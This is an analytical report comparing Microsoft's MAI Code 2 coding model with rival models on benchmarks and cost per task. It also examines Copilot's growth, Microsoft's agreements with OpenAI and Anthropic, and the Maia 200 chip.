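- Claude Opus 5.5: 0.7 × 57.5 + 0.1 × (78.7 + 69.0 + 56.0) = 60.6%

For this bank, MAI Code 2 offers 84% of Opus's performance rather than the advertised 96%. A team that mostly writes scripts and fixes small bugs might get better results from the cheaper model. The 96% figure applies only to a company whose work is split equally among the kinds of task in the four tests, and Microsoft gives no evidence that a typical Copilot customer's work is.

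Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since MAI Code 2 leads on Terminal-Bench by only about five tasks. The model is still a big improvement on the August model, which scored 62.9% on the same version of the benchmark, but it costs far more per token.

In Microsoft's blind comparisons of user interfaces, 258 annotators preferred MAI Code 2's version to a rival's 64% of the time. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* names the rival as GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft had tuned the model for dashboards and charts, so the comparison tested one of its strengths. People can judge how a page looks at a glance, but not whether its code will be easy to change a year later.

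### Is an adequate model enough?

Microsoft's case for MAI Code 2 is that most company programming doesn't need the best model available. Smith (2026), in *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for "Good Enough" Coding Models*, summarises it as a bet that teams need affordable models suited to particular tasks more than top performance on every job. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) describes both models as built for "everyday enterprise coding tasks". Microsoft had taken much the same view of its own staff's work in the summer, when Parikh asked engineers to stop using the most powerful model for everything.

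Two customers quoted on the product page support the argument. A mobile network operator reports that its custom version of Flash does better than GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of its 5G network and costs a fiftieth as much. A maker of automated-driving software fine-tuned Flash on its own past fixes for violations of MISRA, a car-industry coding standard. It says that in 44% of the cases where people had to rework the leading models' fixes, the tuned model produced a fix that was ready to merge, for less than a tenth of the cost.

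The car company's figure is less impressive than it looks because it covers only cases where the leading models had failed, and any reasonably good second model will solve some of those. The company doesn't report how often Flash failed where the leading models had succeeded. Both customers also used a version trained for one narrow task, so their results are better evidence for specialised models than for MAI Code 2 as it comes in Copilot.

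The main objection is that a failed attempt costs far more than its tokens, because an engineer has to notice the failure, diagnose it and redo the work. *GPT-6 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Popular AI, 2026) made this point in September about a cheaper OpenAI model, recommending it for routine work and Opus for difficult changes and "autonomous jobs where a bad run can waste substantial human time".

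Microsoft's figures make it possible to estimate when the objection wins. The dearer model is worth its price if a failure costs more than

break-even cost = extra cost per task ÷ difference in failure rate

At list price, Opus costs $5.69 more per task than MAI Code 2. Its average failure rate is 2.1 points lower, so the break-even cost per failure is $5.69 ÷ 0.021, or about $270. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, each failure would have to waste more than two and a half hours before Opus was worth the extra cost. On work like SWE-Atlas, the difference in failure rate is 14.4 points, which lowers the break-even cost to about $40, or 24 minutes of the engineer's time. Fixing a bad change to a large project can easily take that long. The true break-even cost there is probably somewhat higher, because $5.69 is an average over all four tests and harder tasks usually use more tokens.

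These numbers support Microsoft's position on routine work and its critics' position on the hardest tasks. A company can also try every task with MAI Code 2 first and give Opus only the failures. With the average scores, that costs $0.62 + 0.368 × $6.31, or $2.94 per task, less than half the cost of using Opus for everything. It should also solve more tasks than either model alone.

This works only if somebody notices the failures. Thorough tests will catch most of them automatically. Where tests are thin, a wrong change can pass review and cause problems months later, which would likely cost more than the tokens saved. Choosing the right model in advance is also difficult, as Copilot's Auto router showed when it misjudged requests.

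MAI Code 2 compares less favorably with GPT-6.1 Sol than with Opus. At list price, GPT-6.1 Sol costs only 14 cents more per task than MAI Code 2 and solves 0.9 percentage points more tasks. That difference could easily be luck, but if it is real, GPT-6.1 Sol is the better buy whenever a failure costs more than about $16, or ten minutes of an engineer's time.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* puts Opus's average cost at $5.98 per task on the firm's Intelligence Index, also at maximum effort. This is close to Microsoft's figure of $6.31, which makes it less likely that Microsoft exaggerated what Opus costs, though the match may be a coincidence because most of the index's ten tests are not about coding. Opus wrote 260 million tokens over the whole index, compared with a median of 88 million for similar models. Both firms' figures are per attempt. Dividing Microsoft's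 by the pass rates gives $9.66 per solved task for Opus, $1.19 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $0.98 for MAI Code 2 at list price.

### The leading models of late 2026

Microsoft compared MAI Code 2 with strong models, but not the strongest. GitHub added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to Copilot on the same day as MAI Code 2, so GPT-6.1 Sol, which was in the comparison, already had a successor in the model picker when Microsoft published the results. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Astra second overall that day, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

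Opus 5.5 was a fair choice of rival in one respect, since it beat Anthropic's earlier flagship, Claude Fable 5.1, on important agent benchmarks when it was released in September. Franzen's headline put Opus 5.5's price 60% below Fable 5.1's, which would make Fable 5.1's price about $10 for input and $50 for output, ten times MAI Code 2's list price.

It is hard to say exactly how far MAI Code 2 is behind Fable 5.2 and Astra because their makers and Microsoft report results on different versions of the tests. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best score in its comparison. MAI Code 2 scored 52.0% on version 1.1, so its higher score does not show that Microsoft's cheap model is better. Microsoft used the older version although Cognition had released version 2.0 three weeks before Ignite. It also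 used an old version of Terminal-Bench, when Artificial Analysis had already moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0.

MAI Code 2 scores 14.4 points below Opus on SWE-Atlas, which is a better indication of how far it is behind the leading models. Artificial Analysis ranks both Fable 5.2 and Astra above Opus in general ability, so MAI Code 2 probably trails them by at least as much on complex work across a large project.

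In the days after the launch, TrustList found no independent test that included MAI Code 2, and Aleinikov reported that engineers on Hacker News were waiting for Artificial Analysis to measure it. The most useful test would run the model in a harness other than Copilot's, at ordinary reasoning effort, and count the tokens per solved task. That will be easier once Microsoft releases the model on OpenRouter, as promised.

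## Copilot's usage and Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI and Anthropic

Sophia reported in May that Microsoft wanted its coding model to increase the use of GitHub Copilot. At the launch, Suleyman gave a second purpose, writing that Microsoft AI's work was "all about long term self-sufficiency for Microsoft and our partners". Copilot grew after June, but GitHub had changed its prices the day before the model launched, so the model's effect is hard to isolate.

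### Copilot's numbers before and after June

Copilot grew rapidly before Microsoft had its own coding model. In January 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported 4.7 million paid Copilot subscribers, 75% more than a year earlier. Subscriptions to Pro+, then the most expensive plan for individuals, had risen 77% in one quarter. In April, Microsoft (2026) reported that nearly 140,000 organisations used Copilot, that enterprise subscribers had nearly tripled in a year, and that use of Copilot CLI was nearly doubling every month.

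In July, eight weeks after the launch, Microsoft (2026) reported 50 million Copilot users. That is more than ten times the January figure, but the two figures measure different things. The 50 million presumably include people on the free plan, and Nadella didn't say whether he meant monthly users or everyone who had ever tried Copilot. He told investors that business subscriptions had kept growing but gave no number. His remarks included no single measure that covers the months both before and after June.

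Nadella also said that Copilot's revenue had "accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter", which most likely means that revenue from April to June was over 60% higher than in the previous quarter. Of those three months, only June had the new billing. If April and May had each brought in as much as an average month of the previous quarter, June would have had to bring in 2.8 times as much. Copilot was already growing, so June's jump was probably smaller, but a 60% rise in one quarter is hard to explain without the price change.

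Microsoft's model can have contributed very little to that quarter, because it was on sale for only 29 days and reached business customers only in the last few of those. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, credited the new billing for Copilot's better-than-expected sales and improving profit margins. In April she had warned that heavy use of Copilot was reducing margins. Brad Reback, an analyst at Stifel, told Microsoft on the October call that the billing change had "unlocked a ton of revenue growth".

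By October, the credits that customers spent on GitHub's agent features had more than doubled since the new billing began, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) and Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026). Credits measure what the work cost, so the increase could mean that people gave agents more work or that they chose more expensive models. Microsoft's own model is cheap, so it could have raised the total only if its low price led people to run many more jobs.

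The best evidence that the model affected usage is still Microsoft's trial through Auto, in which users given Haiku came back less often. That trial compared two small models among people who already used Copilot, so it can't show whether anyone left Claude Code for Copilot because of MAI-Code-1-Flash.

### How much of Copilot's work Microsoft's models do

Microsoft has not published the share of Copilot requests that its own models handle. In July, Nadella said only that "millions of developers" had used MAI-Code-1-Flash. In October, he said the small coding model, by then mainly the August version, had 3 million users in the previous month.

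The model's 3 million users equal 6% of the 50 million Copilot users reported in July. If the 50 million included everyone who had ever tried Copilot, the model's share of active users was higher. Its share of Copilot's work could differ from its share of users, because someone who asked it one question in September counts the same as someone who ran it all day. Auto assigned the model to many of the 3 million, who never chose it themselves.

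On the October call, Nadella said that MAI-Cyber, a security model, ran more than 40% of the scans in one of Microsoft's tools for finding software flaws. Microsoft must have similar records for GitHub Copilot, but it hasn't published its in-house model's share. The figure may be unimpressive, or the company may not want to show OpenAI and Anthropic how much of their work it has replaced. Nadella's statement that 90% of Copilot queries use an automatic mode was about Microsoft's general assistant for office work, not GitHub Copilot.

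### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Claude Code grew much faster than Copilot in the first half of 2026. 字母榜's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, gives its annualised revenue, which is what a product would earn in a year if it kept earning at its current rate:

| Date in 2026 | Claude Code's annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| February | about $2.5 billion |
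| End of March | over $6 billion |
| End of April | over $10 billion |
| June | over $14 billion |
| 10 August | $15.1 billion |

The August figure is an estimate by TickerTrends, a company that tracks business data.

Microsoft doesn't publish Copilot's revenue in dollars, but its prices set rough limits. The 4.7 million subscribers in January would have brought in $2.2 billion a year if all had paid $39 a month, the price of the Pro+ and Enterprise plans, and less than $0.6 billion if all had paid the $10 price of Pro. Charges for extra use would add to both amounts. Copilot was therefore probably earning less than Claude Code by February. Copilot's revenue then rose by about 60% in the spring quarter, while Claude Code's annualised revenue more than doubled.

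Claude Code's growth slowed over the summer, and OpenAI's Codex gained on it. Codex is a coding agent with the same name as the 2021 model behind the first version of Copilot. TickerTrends estimated that Codex grew 20.8% and Claude Code 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August. Later that month, the head of Codex announced that it had passed 20 million weekly users. That total may include people who don't program, since OpenAI's July figure of 10 million users combined Codex with ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks.

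Copilot's 50 million users and Codex's 20 million can't be ranked, because one figure is a weekly count, which is much stricter than a count with no stated period like the other. User numbers are also a poor guide to income. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many Codex users belong to companies that spend heavily. Neither article gives a figure for Cursor, the other rival that Holmes named in May.

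*Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies take 70% of what businesses spend on AI coding, and that one is far ahead of the other. Claude Code's revenue makes Anthropic the likely leader. If OpenAI is second, Copilot, Cursor and every other product share the remaining $10 billion or so.

Microsoft still earns something when programmers choose a rival's agent, because many of them keep their code on GitHub. By October, agents were opening more than a third of all pull requests there, and the number had grown sixfold in six months. Those figures cover every company's agents, so they are weak evidence of Copilot's position. Anthropic also earns money when Copilot does well. According to 虎嗅网, most of Anthropic's revenue comes from selling access to its models, and Microsoft is one of the customers.

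### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

Three announcements set out the main terms between the companies. Microsoft announced a new agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and a revision in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic made the third announcement in November 2025. All three mention Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
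|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Licence to models and products through 2032, no longer exclusive since April 2026 | Claude stays in Microsoft's Copilot products, and Foundry's customers can use it |
| Microsoft's own models | Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with others since October 2025 | No restriction announced |
| Money to Microsoft | $250 billion of additional Azure purchases, and a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a cap | $30 billion of Azure purchases |
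| Money from Microsoft | No share of revenue since April 2026 | An investment of up to $5 billion, plus payment for the use of Claude |
| Microsoft's stake | About 27% in October 2025 | Not announced |

Until October 2025, Microsoft was not free to independently pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The new agreement allowed this, but capped the computing power of Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone had declared AGI achieved. The cap was far above what the leading models of the time had needed, so it would not have affected a small coding model even if Microsoft had built one from OpenAI's technology.

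Microsoft's licence under the October agreement lets it send requests to OpenAI's models and also gives it rights to their parameters and to the code for running and fine-tuning them. Rights of this kind explain how it could turn GPT-5 mini into Raptor mini. Microsoft announced nothing similar for Claude. It can offer Claude in Copilot, but Anthropic keeps control of the model.

The April revision made Microsoft's income from OpenAI more predictable but its access to OpenAI's models less exclusive. Under the October terms, OpenAI's payments would have ended once an expert panel confirmed that it had reached AGI. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft for its customers, notes that the revision removed this condition. In exchange, OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Amazon had already planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Once Amazon's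 customers can get the same models, offering them no longer sets Microsoft apart, which gives Microsoft one more reason to train its own.

The difference between the two suppliers also affects Microsoft's costs. Two days after the April revision, Hood told investors that the technology Microsoft gets from its partnerships is "obviously free to us for a long time". She almost certainly wasn't referring to Claude. Microsoft pays to run the computers when Copilot answers a question with an OpenAI model, and it also has to pay Anthropic when Copilot uses Claude.

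MAI-Code-1-Flash therefore saves Microsoft more when it replaces Claude Haiku than when it replaces a small OpenAI model that needs the same amount of computing. Microsoft promised in November 2025 to keep Claude available in GitHub Copilot, but it didn't promise to keep it as the default in Copilot's agents, so it could send most routine agent work to its own models without breaking that promise.

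### OpenAI as a customer

Microsoft depends on OpenAI for revenue as well as for models. According to 界面's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (2026), which cites a regulatory filing, Microsoft earned $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the financial year to June 2026. Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) reports $10 billion for the next quarter, which was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than Microsoft made from Xbox.

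Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, calls this dependence an enormous risk. The 70% is a rough estimate. In April, when Microsoft last gave a figure for its whole AI business, that business was earning at a rate of $37 billion a year. The $24.1 billion from OpenAI is 65% of that, but the comparison is imprecise because the $24.1 billion is a total for twelve months of fast growth and the $37 billion is a rate at a single moment. OpenAI accounted for 7% of Microsoft's total revenue for the year, which was over $331 billion.

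A coding model can't do much to reduce Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI buys computing power from Microsoft to train and run its own products, and will need it whether or not Copilot's users switch to MAI Code 2. Its commitments are long-term, and in January they made up about 45%, or roughly $280 billion, of the $625 billion in business that Microsoft had under contract but hadn't yet delivered. Microsoft can reduce the risk only by selling more to other customers. Nadella told investors in October that he wanted a broad range of customers, and that selling capacity to four large ones was "not a business as far as I'm concerned".

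### The outside models still in Copilot

GitHub has added outside models to Copilot since June, including some that do the same work as Microsoft's own. It added two of OpenAI's newest models on the same day as MAI Code 2. For hard debugging and changes across many files, subscribers can use GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 instead of MAI Code 2. For short, routine jobs, they can use GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 instead of MAI Code 2 Flash.

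GitHub's Agent HQ feature also lets a customer direct complete agents from rivals Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Cognition to work on the customer's code on GitHub. Someone who uses one of these agents may use neither Microsoft's model nor its harness.

In October GitHub made Copilot Fusion broadly available. It uses several models together on programming work. Nadella said that it matched the leading models' quality up to 40% faster and at up to 77% lower cost, but later in the same call he gave the figures as 45% and 75%. He didn't name the models or the tasks, so the numbers are hard to check. He explained the idea by saying that a customer should want Anthropic and OpenAI to "compete for your workload, not once a quarter, but for every task".

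A system like this needs outside models to choose from. Microsoft's own models lower the cost of the cheap options, so the expensive models can do only the parts of a job that require them.

### The Maia 200 chip

Microsoft also relies on Nvidia, whose chips run most leading AI models. In January 2026 Microsoft began using its own chip, Maia 200, to try to do more of this work on its own hardware. Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026) describes it as a chip for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. RCPmag (2026) reports that the chip has 216 gigabytes of memory, a memory speed of 7 terabytes per second and a power limit of 750 watts.

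At one byte per parameter, MAI-Code-1-Flash fits on a single chip, with 79 gigabytes left for the text that users are working on. MAI-Thinking-1, which has about a trillion parameters, would need at least five chips.

To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read the model's 5 billion active parameters, or about 5 gigabytes. At 7 terabytes per second, it can do this at most 1,400 times a second. At RCPmag's figure of 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, its processors could handle the arithmetic for about 500,000 tokens a second. With a single user, the processors would spend nearly all their time waiting for the memory. Microsoft therefore has to serve many users at once, so that each read from memory helps to produce several tokens. Real speeds are well below both limits, because the chip also has to read each user's earlier text.

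Microsoft claims that Maia 200 delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it already had. Suleyman said at Build that the chip also delivers 1.4 times the performance per watt when it runs MAI models. At that rate, the same work takes 71% of the electricity, or a data centre with a fixed power supply can serve 40% more requests. Serving more requests is more valuable than saving electricity while demand exceeds the capacity Microsoft can build, as Hood said it still did in October.

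One gain is measured in dollars and the other in watts, so they can't be multiplied to show that Maia 200 is 1.82 times better. The comparison behind the 1.4 figure is also not entirely clear. In Microsoft AI's keynote transcript, Suleyman mentions testing MAI-Thinking-1 on Maia 200 against Nvidia's GB200, then says the gain comes "on top of" the 30%. He probably meant that adapting the models and the chip to each other added to the chip's own gain. He gave no separate result for the coding model.

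The chip gives Microsoft's models less of an advantage over OpenAI's than the 1.4 figure suggests. Microsoft planned from the start to run OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the chip, and by July the chip was running models from both companies. It lowers the cost of every model that Microsoft runs itself. This reduces Microsoft's dependence on Nvidia, but also makes it cheaper to keep using OpenAI's models.

Training still depends on Nvidia. Microsoft AI trained its base model on Nvidia chips, and Suleyman advertised a new cluster of them at the launch. Reinforcement learning may be easier to move to Microsoft's own chip, Maia 200. According to Lockwood, the largest such job for MAI-Thinking-1 used 4,096 chips to produce the model's attempts at tasks and only 768 to update its parameters. Producing attempts is inference, so 84% of the chips were doing the kind of work Maia 200 was designed for. Microsoft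 has said that its superintelligence team will use the chip for this purpose.

### Self-sufficiency or a cheap tier

Suleyman's phrase "long term self-sufficiency" suggests that Microsoft wants to be able to do without OpenAI and Anthropic, and its spending on training supports that reading. If Microsoft had only wanted a cheap coding model, it could have fine-tuned one of OpenAI's, as it had done with Raptor mini, or downloaded Alibaba's Qwen. Instead, Microsoft AI trained a large base model from scratch, and by October it had finished the initial training of a second, MAI-Base-2. Nadella said that MAI-Base-2 had needed between a twelfth and a quarter of the computing power of comparable open models, and that future MAI models for reasoning, coding and security would build on it.

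Microsoft has also started to use its own models in place of OpenAI's outside GitHub. In July Nadella said that MAI-Code-1-Flash did the most common tasks in Excel about as well as GPT-5.6 and at much lower cost. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI runs out after 2032. If its own models are not good enough by then, it will have to negotiate for OpenAI's next models without the advantage of an existing licence.

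The other reading is that Microsoft wants a cheap model for ordinary work and a stronger position with its suppliers, while it continues to sell their best models. Nadella's description of the goal fits this reading better. He told investors in October that Microsoft aims to match the leading models three to six months after their release, at a fraction of the training cost. Microsoft therefore plans to stay behind the leading models, and customers who want the best one will need another company's. On Microsoft's own tests, MAI Code 2 came close to Claude Opus 5.5 on average about two months after Opus was released. To meet the six-month goal on SWE-Atlas, Microsoft has until roughly March 2027 to close a 14-point gap.

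Microsoft also makes money from the outside models. Hood said in October that high-quality, high-priced models had helped cloud revenue in the previous quarter and that Microsoft earned good margins on them. Microsoft owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so pushing either out of Copilot would hurt a company in which it has a stake. Between April and June, it recorded a gain of $3.2 billion on its investment in Anthropic.

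The bargaining argument is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology for free until 2032, so it has little to gain by threatening to leave. Anthropic charges for use, and a customer that can move routine work to its own model has a better chance of getting a discount. There is no public evidence that Microsoft has obtained one for this reason, but large companies usually keep price negotiations secret, so there might be none even if it had.

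Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* gives a third reason, which is that every model in a product should be replaceable because any model a business depends on could disappear after a security incident, a policy dispute or a geopolitical change. Microsoft had some experience of this, having restricted its staff's use of Claude Fable 5 in June because of Anthropic's rules on storing data. A replacement has to be good enough to keep a product running, which is a much lower standard than matching the best model on every task.

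So far Microsoft has behaved more like a company building a cheap tier. If it wanted to stop relying on its suppliers soon, it would have little reason to add OpenAI's newest models on the day it released its own, or to build Fusion around competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. The base models and the chip might allow self-sufficiency later. For now, both aims need much the same investment, because Microsoft has to build a model that can replace Claude on routine work before it can build one that replaces it on hard work. The aims will be easier to tell apart once Microsoft has a coding model that matches Opus on large projects and must decide whether Copilot's agents should use it by default.
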